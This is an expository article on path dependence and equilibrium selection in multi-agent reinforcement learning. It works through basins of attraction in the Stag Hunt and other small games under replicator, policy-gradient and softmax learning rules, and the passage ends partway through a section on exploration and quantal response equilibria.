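# Path dependence and equilibrium selection in multi-agent reinforcement learning

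## Games with several possible outcomes, and agents that learn to play them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to get more reward. Its reward also depends on what the other agents do, and they are changing their behaviour too. As a result, the rules of a game often do not determine its outcome. The same agents trained on the same game may end one run cooperating and the next in conflict. In some games their behaviour never settles, and it keeps cycling or changes without a pattern.

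Researchers describe these differences with two terms that are easy to confuse. Path dependence means that the final outcome depends on the starting point or early events, not only on the game. Equilibrium selection is the question of which of several equilibria the players or learners reach, and why. Distinguishing the two precisely requires some game theory and two learning formulas.

### Four small games

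In its simplest form, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A general-sum game has no such restriction, so the players' interests may partly agree and partly conflict. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, counts every market and every system whose agents have separate owners as general-sum.

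Four two-player games are enough for most of the arguments. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Chicken | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
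| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

| Matching Pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A strategy may be mixed, meaning the player picks its action at random with fixed probabilities.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one equilibrium. A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so both players defect and get 1 each, although both would have gotten 3 if they had cooperated.

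The Stag Hunt has three equilibria: both players hunt Stag, both hunt Hare, or each hunts Stag with probability 3/4. The third is a mixed equilibrium because hunting Stag then gives an average payoff of 4 × 3/4 = 3, the same as hunting Hare. The Stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant (it gives both players more), while the Hare equilibrium is risk-dominant (Hare is the safer choice for a player unsure of its partner).

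Chicken also has three equilibria. In two of them, one player swerves and the other drives straight, and each player prefers the one in which the other swerves. In the third, mixed equilibrium, each player swerves half the time and earns 2 on average. Matching Pennies has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with equal odds, because an opponent could exploit any predictable choice.

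The counts are all odd because every game without special numerical ties has an odd number of equilibria. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) bases one of its constructions on this known result.

### Games that last

Learning agents usually face situations that unfold over many steps. The standard model is the Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward function for each agent. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, scales a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ. A policy, written πᵢ for agent i, gives the probability of each action in each state. The value Vᵢ is agent i's expected total discounted reward when all agents follow their policies.

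The definition of a Nash equilibrium carries over. Writing π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except i, the policies marked with a star form an equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ,

$$V_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*).$$

Fink proved in 1964 that every finite discounted Markov game has at least one such equilibrium. It may have many.

The simplest example is a small game played repeatedly. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models repeated play with five states, one for the opening round and one for each of the four combinations of actions the players could have chosen in the previous round. A policy is then five probabilities, one for each state. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one equilibrium when played once, which is mutual defection. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium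 when the game is repeated with memory, but patient players also have a cooperative equilibrium, in which both cooperate in the opening round and after mutual cooperation, and defect otherwise. A player who breaks this pattern earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round, and so gains nothing by deviating if the discount factor γ is at least 1/2.

### When a long game is a social dilemma

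In the Prisoner's Dilemma "defect" is a single action. In a long game it is a whole pattern of behaviour, and somebody has to decide which patterns count. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave the definition that later work builds on. They start from four payoffs: R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector, and T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator. A one-shot game is a social dilemma if

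- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being the victim of a defector;
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and suffering exploitation;
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

Three of the four games pass, for different reasons.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) | Equilibria in one round |
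|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | yes | yes | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | no | yes | 3 |

Matching Pennies has no cooperative action and drops out.

A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one labelled cooperative and the other defecting. To test a candidate, a researcher takes a policy from each set, lets every pairing play the full game, and records the long-run payoffs as R, P, S and T. The game qualifies if these payoffs satisfy the inequalities for some starting states.

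Labelling a policy as cooperative or defecting involves judgement, because cooperativeness usually comes in degrees. Leibo and colleagues set two thresholds on a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires a beam at its rival in their game Gathering. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither.

### Two learning rules

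A learning rule is the formula by which an agent changes its policy after experience. Q-learning keeps an estimate Qᵢ(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows when agent i takes action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here rᵢ is the reward received, s′ is the state that followed, and the max term is the agent's estimate for the best action a′ available in that state. The bracket is the gap between the latest evidence and the old estimate, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the agent closes. In single rounds of the Stag Hunt, there are no future rewards to count. With α = 0.1, an agent that rates Stag at 2 and earns 4 raises its estimate to 2.2. If it hunts Stag again and its partner hunts Hare, it earns 0 and the estimate falls to 1.98.

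A Q-learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally tries another. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the initial estimates influence which policy a pair of Q-learners learns, according to *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023).

Policy-gradient methods skip the table of estimates and adjust the policy directly:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_i} V_i(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)$$

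Here θᵢ is the set of parameters of agent i's policy, n is the number of agents, and α is again a step size. The symbol ∇ is the slope of agent i's value with respect to its own parameters, so the agent takes a small step in the direction that raises its value fastest. In the Stag Hunt, if an agent hunts Stag with probability p and its partner does so with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is 4pq + 3(1 − p), and the slope in p is 4q − 3. The agent therefore moves towards Stag if its partner hunts Stag more than three quarters of the time, and towards Hare if less. In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where p and q are the probabilities of cooperating, the slope is −(1 + q), which is negative whatever the partner does.

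### Why the environment moves

An agent that applies such a rule to its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment is called an independent learner, or in some papers a "naive learner". Independent learning is the simplest approach, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it has achieved strong results in some cooperative and competitive tasks. However, it relies on an assumption that is false in most situations where people use it.

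The approach is correct if all the other agents keep their policies fixed. Garrido-Merchán proves that the remaining agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, whose solution is its best response to the others. This no longer holds when the other agents also learn. Suppose the partner in a Stag Hunt hunts Stag 90 percent of the time. Stag is then worth 3.6 on average, more than Hare. If the partner updates its policy and hunts Stag only 60 percent of the time, Stag is worth 2.4 and Hare becomes the better choice, although the rules of the game have not changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It removes the guarantee that Q-learning converges, and it makes stored experience misleading, because that experience records encounters with partners that have since changed their behavior.

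Leibo and colleagues regarded this as a feature of the real situation that a model should include, though an engineer would see it as a defect. They wanted to know what social effects emerge when every agent follows a given rule.

### Settling, cycling and chaos

The agents' policies together form one point in a space of joint policies, and learning moves that point. In the long run, the point may come to rest, cycle, or move chaotically, which means that it follows fixed rules but tiny differences at the start grow until its path cannot be predicted. Biggar and colleagues note that the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, from the early 1900s, rules out chaos in two-dimensional systems, which include games between two players with two actions each. The theorem applies to continuous time, however, so agents that learn in discrete steps can still behave chaotically. *Towards a taxonomy of learning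 dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found that long-memory learners settled immediately in coordination games and in games solvable by dominance. Where the only equilibrium was mixed, as in Matching Pennies, they went into cycles or low-dimensional chaos.

Learning is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play, in which each player responds optimally to the record of the other's past actions, fails to reach one in some games. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) traces the modern study of game dynamics to that result. According to Biggar and colleagues, nobody has since found a rule that is practical to compute at each step and reaches an equilibrium in every game from every starting point.

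Learners can also fail to settle on the equilibrium when a game has only one. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports simulations of two Q-learners with no memory of past play. Each has two dollars and decides whether to put them into a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for every such g, but the agents learned to defect only when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated much of the time, though imperfectly and in cycles.

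### Path dependence without selection, and selection without path dependence

Path dependence is a property of a process. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) illustrates it with an urn that starts with one maroon and one brown ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another. If the new ball always has the same colour as the one drawn, the share of maroon balls eventually settles, but it can settle at 80 percent, 63 percent or any other value, depending on the early draws. If the new ball always has the opposite colour, the share always approaches one half, so history affects the odds at every step but not the long-run share.

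Long-run dependence is the kind that matters for learning agents. Page reserves the term "path dependence" for processes in which the order of past events matters, and distinguishes it from sensitivity to the starting point. A wider sense that includes both is more useful for learning agents, because a different initial policy or different chance events early in training can each lead to a different final outcome.

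The question of equilibrium selection arises whenever a game's payoff table has more than one equilibrium, even before a learner is specified. Convergence proofs tend to leave it open. Those for policy gradient cover agents that start close enough to a stable equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) points out that these proofs do not determine which equilibrium agents reach from an arbitrary start.

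Path dependence and equilibrium selection often occur together. If two policy-gradient learners in the Stag Hunt both begin with probability q = 0.8 of hunting Stag, the slope 4q − 3 is positive and they converge to mutual Stag. If both begin at q = 0.7, the slope is negative and they converge to mutual Hare. Each outcome has its own basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it, so in this example the starting point determines which equilibrium the learners reach.

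Random errors can instead determine which equilibrium the agents play. Garrido-Merchán takes a Stag Hunt in which a lone Stag hunter earns 1 rather than 0, and lets the agents revise their choices one at a time, usually picking the better action. The temperature sets how often they pick the worse one. In the long run, the pair spends 85.3 percent of its time at mutual Hare and 11.5 percent at mutual Stag at a temperature of 0.5, and 99.995 percent at mutual Hare at 0.1. (With the payoff of 0 from the table above, the same calculation gives Hare 97.7 percent at a temperature of 0.5.) These shares are the same for every starting point, because errors can carry the pair from any combination of actions to any other. The process therefore favours one of the game's several equilibria without path dependence in the long run. It can take a long time to reach that equilibrium, though. At a temperature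 of 0.1, a pair that begins at mutual Stag needs roughly 44,000 revisions on average to arrive at mutual Hare.

Matching Pennies, by contrast, has only one equilibrium, so there is nothing to select, but the starting point still matters if the players follow the replicator dynamics. In these equations, a strategy's share grows in proportion to how much better than average it does. If p and q are the two players' probabilities of Heads, the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant, and the players circle the equilibrium forever on the loop where they started. Garrido-Merchán demonstrates the same effect in rock-paper-scissors. In Matching Pennies, players who start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5 keep p between 0.4 and 0.6, while a start at p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 makes p swing between 0.1 and 0.9. The average payoff over each loop is zero in both cases, so one cannot tell from average rewards alone which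 loop the players are on, or whether they are moving at all.

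## Basins of attraction: how the start and the learning rule decide the outcome

In the earlier Stag Hunt example, both agents began with the same probability of hunting Stag, and a starting probability of 3/4 separated the pairs that ended at mutual Stag from those that ended at mutual Hare. Suppose one agent begins at 0.95 and the other at 0.50. The agent at 0.50 moves towards Stag because its partner is above 3/4, while the agent at 0.95 moves towards Hare because its partner is below 3/4. The outcome depends on which agent crosses 3/4 first, and therefore on how fast each one learns.

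The learning speeds therefore help determine the boundary between the two outcomes' basins of attraction, called the basin boundary or separatrix. Learners that start exactly on it reach neither outcome, but the slightest push off it sends them toward one or the other. With two agents and two actions, the possible starts form a square, with the first agent's probability of Stag, p, along one side and the second agent's, q, along the other. The boundary is then a curve, and the size of a basin is its share of the square's area.

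### The Stag Hunt under the replicator dynamics

The replicator dynamics began as a model of biological evolution, but they also describe a learning agent. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which presents a software library for learning in games, points out that running them in discrete steps gives a standard algorithm called multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge. An agent using it keeps a weight for each action and multiplies that weight by a factor that grows with the action's payoff.

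With Stag's advantage over Hare again equal to 4q − 3, the replicator equations are

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(4q-3), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)(4p-3).$$

For most starting points in the square, the signs alone determine the outcome. If both agents start with a probability of playing Stag above 3/4 (1/16 of the square), both probabilities rise and the pair reaches mutual Stag. If both start below 3/4 (9/16 of the square), the pair reaches mutual Hare. The remaining 6/16, where one agent starts above 3/4 and the other below, requires a calculation.

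Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves each variable on its own side:

$$\frac{4p-3}{p(1-p)}\,dp = \frac{4q-3}{q(1-q)}\,dq.$$

Integrating both sides shows that 3 ln p + ln(1 − p) − 3 ln q − ln(1 − q) never changes as the agents learn. Equivalently, the ratio of p³(1 − p) to q³(1 − q) keeps its starting value. The boundary consists of the paths that run into the mixed equilibrium at (0.75, 0.75), where the ratio is 1. On the boundary, therefore, p³(1 − p) = q³(1 − q), or p³ − q³ = p⁴ − q⁴. One solution is the diagonal p = q, along which agents with equal starts move away from the mixed equilibrium. Dividing out the factor p − q leaves the boundary itself:

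$$p^2 + pq + q^2 = (p+q)(p^2+q^2).$$

This curve runs from the corner (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to the corner (1, 0). With s = p + q and d = p − q, the curve is d² = s²(3 − 2s)/(2s − 1) for s between 1 and 1.5. Integrating over s gives the Hare basin an area of 1/4 + 3π/16. The Stag basin has the remaining 3/4 − 3π/16, or about 16.1 percent of the square.

Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, used the same method on a slightly different Stag Hunt. Two agents get 5 each if both hunt Stag and 2 each if both hunt Hare, and an agent that hunts Hare while its partner hunts Stag gets 4. Stag is better if the partner hunts it more than two thirds of the time, and the Stag basin covers 26.4 percent of starting points.

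### The same start under other rules

Policy gradient applied directly to the probabilities drops the factors p(1 − p) and q(1 − q):

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 4q-3, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = 4p-3,$$

with each probability stopping when it reaches 0 or 1. Adding the two equations shows that the gap between p + q and 1.5 grows exponentially in whichever direction it starts, while subtracting them shows that the difference between the agents shrinks. The boundary is therefore the straight line p + q = 1.5. It cuts off a triangle at the Stag corner with an area of exactly 12.5 percent.

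Even with the game and the start fixed, the outcome can depend on the learning rule. From (0.95, 0.50), the plain gradient leads the agents to mutual Hare, because p + q is only 1.45. The replicator dynamics lead them to mutual Stag, whose basin is the region where (p + q)(p² + q²) is larger than p² + pq + q². Here the two values are 1.671 and 1.628. Under the plain gradient, p initially falls at a rate of 1 while q rises at 0.8. Under the replicator dynamics, p falls at only 0.0475 while q rises at 0.2, because the factor p(1 − p) is tiny when an agent almost always hunts Stag. This gives q time to rise before p has fallen far.

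Most deep-learning agents use neither of these rules exactly. They keep a score for each action and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the policy gradient for this case, in which each score changes by the action's probability times its advantage over the average payoff. This is the right-hand side of the replicator equation, but it changes the scores rather than the probabilities, and converting scores into probabilities brings in the factor p(1 − p) a second time. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, 2019) proposed a one-line change to policy gradient that skips the extra factor and recovers the replicator dynamics, because softmax policy gradient adapts poorly even when the environment changes only mildly. In the Stag Hunt, this slow adaptation helps cooperation, since an agent that almost always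 plays Stag barely changes while its partner learns. Repeating the area calculation numerically for the softmax rule gives a Stag basin of about 20 percent.

| Learning rule | Speed of p | Stag basin | If p starts at 0.95, q must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4q − 3 | 12.5% | 0.55 |
| Replicator dynamics | p(1 − p)(4q − 3) | 16.1% | 0.42 |
| Softmax policy gradient | p²(1 − p)²(4q − 3), up to a constant | about 20% | 0.22 |

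All three rules agree when the two agents start with the same probability, because the dividing line is then 3/4 whatever the speed. This is why older results can seem to contradict the table. *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules* (Golman and Page, 2009) restates a known result that in symmetric two-action games the replicator dynamics have the same basins as the best-response dynamics, in which agents steadily switch to whichever action is currently best. The paper models one large population whose members play each other, so every start lies on the diagonal of the square.

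When rewards are sampled and training time is finite, researchers have to estimate a basin by running the learners. Shcherbinin and colleagues trained ordinary policy-gradient agents in a Stag Hunt from each point of a 21-by-21 grid, and 27.0 percent of the starts led to cooperation. A separate test with 80 random seeds gave 31 percent, with a confidence interval from 22 to 42 percent, so the estimate is rough even in a game this small. Their main interest was opponent shaping, which enlarged the cooperative basin. In games with neural-network policies, they could no longer see the basin's boundary.

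### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In every version so far, the better equilibrium has the smaller basin. Two concepts from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 book on equilibrium selection, payoff dominance and risk dominance, explain why. Mutual Stag is payoff-dominant because it gives each player 4 instead of 3.

Risk dominance concerns what a player loses by being wrong about its partner. *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection* (Zhang, 2012) states Harsanyi and Selten's criterion for two-player, two-action games as a product test. Each equilibrium's product is the amount one player would lose by deviating alone, multiplied by the amount the other would lose by doing the same. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A player who leaves mutual Stag loses 4 − 3 = 1, so the product is 1. A player who leaves mutual Hare loses 3 − 0 = 3, so the product is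 9, and mutual Hare is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant action is also the one that earns more on average against a partner equally likely to take either action. Here Stag earns 2 and Hare earns 3.

In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium always has the larger basin under the replicator dynamics. In the Stag Hunt, let h be the payoff for hunting Hare. Stag is worth choosing if the partner hunts it with probability above h/4, and mutual Stag is risk-dominant if this threshold is below one half, which means h is below 2. Under the plain gradient, the Stag basin covers 12.5 percent of starting points at h = 3, 28 percent at h = 2.5 and 50 percent at h = 2.

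The size of the reward for cooperating, by contrast, can have no effect on the basins. Suppose an agent receives an extra 100 whenever its partner hunts Stag, whatever it does itself. Mutual Stag now gives each agent 104, and mutual Hare still gives each 3. But an agent that hunts Hare while its partner hunts Stag now gets 103, so the advantage of Stag is still 4q − 3 and all the basins above are unchanged. Independent learners respond to the difference their own action makes to their reward, and the extra 100 depends only on the partner's action.

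### Where risk dominance stops predicting the larger basin

Even with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium can have the smaller basin if the players' payoffs differ in scale. In one of Zhang's examples, converted into payoffs, two players get nothing unless they choose the same action. Matching on the first action pays player A 4 and player B 0.7, and matching on the second pays them 6 and 0.3. The product of the two players' payoffs is 2.8 for the first action and 1.8 for the second, so the first is risk-dominant, but the second has the larger basin. B's payoffs are so small that B's strategy hardly changes, and the outcome follows A's preference. Multiplying B's payoffs by five keeps the first action risk-dominant and gives it the larger basin. *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2015) finds that an equilibrium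 has the larger basin if it is risk-dominant and is also reached by players who start out choosing each action with equal probability.

Under the replicator dynamics, multiplying an agent's payoffs by a constant has the same effect as multiplying its learning rate, so learning rates also move basin boundaries. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, 3 and 0, when the second agent learns far faster than the first, it settles on Stag or Hare while the first agent's strategy has barely changed. Its choice then depends only on whether p exceeds 3/4, and the Stag basin approaches 25 percent of the square, up from 16 percent.

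With three players, two tests that always agree in a symmetric two-player game can select different equilibria. Suppose that a stag hunt gives each agent 4 if all three choose Stag, that a Stag hunter otherwise gets nothing, and that Hare always gives 1.5. An agent loses 2.5 by leaving the all-Stag equilibrium and 1.5 by leaving the all-Hare equilibrium, so the product test selects Stag. The other test assumes that each partner is equally likely to choose either action. Both partners then choose Stag only a quarter of the time, so Stag gives 1 on average and Hare is the better choice. The basins also favour Hare, since agents that all start with the same probability of Stag must start above 0.61 to end up cooperating.

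With three actions, even the learning rules can part company completely. Golman and Page constructed a family of games, indexed by a number N, in which the best-response dynamics and the replicator dynamics lead to different equilibria from almost every start once N is large. These are the row player's payoffs for N = 5:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 1 | −5 | −0.2 |
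| **Action 2** | −123 | 2 | 2 |
| **Action 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game has one equilibrium in which everyone plays action 1 and another in which everyone plays action 2. If a third of the population starts on each action, the payoffs to actions 1, 2 and 3 are −1.4, −39.7 and 0, with an average of −13.7. Under the best-response dynamics, agents switch to action 3, and the shares of the other two actions shrink in proportion. Once fewer than 1.6 percent of agents still play action 1, the heavy penalty on action 2 has shrunk enough to make action 2 the best choice, and the population moves to it. Under the replicator dynamics, an action grows if its payoff is above average. Action 1's payoff is negative but well above average, so action 1 grows while action 2 collapses. Once action 2 is gone, action 1 has a positive payoff and takes over.

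If we compare only actions 1 and 2, the product test selects action 1, because a player loses 124 by leaving it and only 7 by leaving action 2. Best-response learners still end at action 2.

Golman and Page concede that such games are unlikely to occur in practice, and offer a four-action stag hunt as a more realistic example. Its actions are safe, cooperative, predatory and naive, and predatory agents gain by exploiting naive ones. The safe action always yields 2, and mutual cooperation yields N + 1. For N above 2, cooperation is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant over the safe action. Still, for large N, best-response learners reach the safe equilibrium from almost every start. They first switch to the predatory action, so the share of cooperators shrinks, and once few naive agents remain, the safe action becomes the best reply before cooperation does. Replicator learners reach cooperation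 from almost every start, because cooperators earn more than average throughout.

*Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* finds the same tendency across a class of generalised stag hunts: learning by imitating successful others settles on cooperation more often than individual learning from beliefs. For a particular class of coordination games, *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* reports that adding even a small amount of a second learning rule changes which equilibrium the population finds, so the result of mixing rules is not an average of their separate results. These constructed examples show that the payoffs alone are not always enough to predict the outcome, but they do not establish how often real tasks behave this way.

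### What is proved about policy gradient

Multi-step games rarely allow an exact calculation of the basins. The general result available for them concerns what happens near an equilibrium. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, considered games with finitely many states and actions that end at a random time. After each episode, every agent takes a gradient step and projects the result back onto the set of valid policies. They call an equilibrium π* stable if

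$$\langle v(\pi),\, \pi - \pi^* \rangle < 0 \quad \text{for all } \pi \ne \pi^* \text{ close to } \pi^*,$$

where v(π) collects every agent's gradient with respect to its own policy. In words, the agents' gradients, taken together, point back towards the equilibrium. For mutual Stag, the left-hand side is (4q − 3)(p − 1) + (4p − 3)(q − 1). It is −0.12 when both agents are at 0.9 and +0.12 when both are at 0.7, so the condition holds near the equilibrium and fails further out. Mutual Hare is also stable. The mixed equilibrium is not.

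Their main theorem guarantees that every stable equilibrium has a neighbourhood from which policy gradient converges to it with probability at least 1 − δ. δ can be made arbitrarily small if the steps are small enough and shrink at a suitable rate. The agents do not need to know the game. Each can estimate its gradient from its own rewards with REINFORCE, a standard method that increases the probability of the actions taken in an episode in proportion to the episode's total reward. To control the noise in these estimates, each agent must also explore at a rate that slowly declines. If the equilibrium satisfies a somewhat stronger condition, the expected squared distance to it falls at least as fast as 1/√n after n episodes. For equilibria in which no agent randomises, a small change to the projection step lets the agents reach the equilibrium exactly in finitely many episodes.

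The theorem applies to both mutual Stag and mutual Hare, and it doesn't specify the size of the neighbourhood. Giannou and colleagues explain that the guarantee cannot extend to all starts without further assumptions about the game, because there may be several equilibria, or cycles that attract the learners instead. However close the agents start to an equilibrium, an unlucky run of noisy estimates can also carry them out of its basin, possibly permanently. Shcherbinin and colleagues restate the result as convergence with probability 1, which is stronger than the theorem. The proof also assumes a separate probability for every state and action. Giannou and colleagues left neural-network policies and softmax methods, which most practitioners use, to future work.

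### When the start does not matter

If the inequality holds for every joint policy, not just nearby ones, the whole space is one basin. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the left-hand side for mutual defection is −p(1 + q) − q(1 + p), where p and q are the players' probabilities of cooperating. This is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, so gradient learners end up defecting wherever they start.

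J. B. Rosen gave a more general condition in 1965. It requires that for any two different joint strategies x and y,

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \,\big\langle v_i(x) - v_i(y),\; x_i - y_i \big\rangle < 0$$

for some fixed positive weights λᵢ. Games with this property are now called strictly monotone. They have exactly one equilibrium, and agents that follow their gradients, scaled by these weights, reach it from every start. Take two firms that choose quantities x₁ and x₂ of the same product, which sells at a price of 12 − x₁ − x₂ and costs nothing to make. Firm 1's gradient is 12 − 2x₁ − x₂, and firm 2's has the same form. The total output approaches 8, the difference between the firms shrinks to zero, and both end at 4. In the Stag Hunt the difference between the agents also shrinks, but their distance from the mixed equilibrium along the sum p + q grows, and that growth is what preserves the effect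 of the start.

No game given by a payoff table satisfies Rosen's condition in mixed strategies. Player i's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so if x and y differ only in player i's strategy, its gradient is the same at both points and the sum is zero instead of negative. In Matching Pennies, the sum is zero for every pair of points, and replicator learners circle forever. A firm's profit, in contrast, curves downward in its own quantity. Adding a reward for randomness gives a payoff-table game similar curvature, which is one way exploration can erase the effect of the starting point.

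### Why potential games converge, but to several outcomes

Many convergence proofs in multi-agent learning rely on another property. A game is a potential game if a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. The Stag Hunt is one. Assign a potential of 1 to mutual Stag, 3 to mutual Hare and 0 to the two mismatches. The expected potential is then

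$$\Phi(p,q) = pq + 3(1-p)(1-q),$$

and its slope in p is 4q − 3, exactly the first agent's gradient. Both agents are therefore climbing the same hill, although their payoffs differ whenever their actions do. Under any of the three rules in the table above, Φ never falls, so the agents cannot cycle.

But the hill has two peaks, and learners climb whichever one they start under. The peak at mutual Hare has height 3 and the one at mutual Stag has height 1, with a pass of height 0.75 between them at the mixed equilibrium. The height of a peak does not measure how good it is for the agents, who earn more at the lower one. (It does matter for agents that make random errors, which under some learning rules favour the highest peak in the long run. Rules differ here as well, and Binmore and Samuelson, in *Muddling Through*, give a noisy one that can select the payoff-dominant equilibrium.)

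*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition to games with many steps. In a Markov potential game, the potential tracks an agent's expected future reward instead of its immediate payoff. Games in which all agents receive the same reward are always Markov potential games, so even a team with identical interests can settle on a poor equilibrium.

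### Averaging over the possible starts

When the start is unknown, the agents' performance can be averaged over the possible starts. Panageas and Piliouras proved that in two classes of potential games, the replicator dynamics converge to a single point from each start, and the starts that lead to unstable equilibria have a total volume of zero. They therefore weight the welfare of each stable equilibrium by the size of its basin, and call the best achievable welfare divided by this weighted average the average price of anarchy. The ordinary price of anarchy divides by the welfare of the worst equilibrium instead.

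In a game where two players each get 1 if they match on one action, w if they match on the other, and nothing if they fail to match, the worst stable equilibrium is w times worse than the best when w is above 1. The loss from reaching the worse equilibrium can therefore be arbitrarily large. Averaged over starts, however, the loss is small. The largest average price of anarchy across all values of w is between 1.15 and 1.21. The better equilibrium is also the risk-dominant one in these games, so its basin grows with w.

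The Stag Hunt lacks this advantage. With their payoffs, each agent earns 5 × 0.264 + 2 × 0.736 = 2.79 on average, against a possible 5, a ratio of 1.79. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, the average is 3.16 against a possible 4, a ratio of 1.27, which is close to the worst case of 1.33.

These averages also assume that every starting policy is equally likely. Panageas and Piliouras chose this assumption to represent complete ignorance of the agents' initial beliefs, and note that any other distribution could replace it. The choice strongly affects the averages. If both agents start with a probability of Stag between 0.4 and 0.6, as they would if they began by acting roughly at random, all three learning rules always lead to mutual Hare. These starting points all lie outside the 16 percent of the square that leads to mutual Stag.

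## Exploration and random errors: when the starting point is forgotten

Under the learning rules of the previous section, a pair that reaches mutual Stag stays there, because neither agent has a reason to go back to Hare. In practice, most agents are trained to keep trying actions they currently rate lower, so the outcome may no longer depend on where they started. Constant exploration changes each action's expected reward against the other agents and can remove an equilibrium. Rare errors leave the equilibria unchanged but eventually move the agents from one to another.

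### Q-learning at a fixed temperature

Many Q-learners explore by softmax choice, also called Boltzmann exploration. The agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is its estimate of the action's value and T is the temperature. If it rates one action higher than another by T, it takes the higher-rated one about 2.7 times as often. When T is near 0, it almost always takes the action it rates highest, and when T is very high, it chooses almost at random.

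Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, derive the equations that such agents follow if they update their estimates many times for each change of policy. For the Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, 3 and 0, the derivation is short. Softmax choice makes ln(p/(1 − p)) equal to the gap between the agent's estimates for Stag and Hare, divided by T. Learning moves that gap towards Stag's current advantage, 4q − 3. With a suitable unit of time, this gives

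$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\left[\,4q-3 - T\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\,\right],$$

and the same equation with p and q swapped for the other agent. At T = 0 these are the replicator dynamics. The extra term pulls p back towards one half, more strongly the higher the temperature. Garrido-Merchán notes that the equation is exact only for a variant of Q-learning that updates the estimates of all actions at once. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the action taken and follows the equation approximately.

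The rest points of these dynamics are quantal response equilibria, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 to describe players who make mistakes. In such an equilibrium every agent's policy is a softmax response to the policies of the others:

$$\pi_i(a) = \frac{\exp\big(u_i(a,\pi_{-i})/T\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(u_i(a',\pi_{-i})/T\big)},$$

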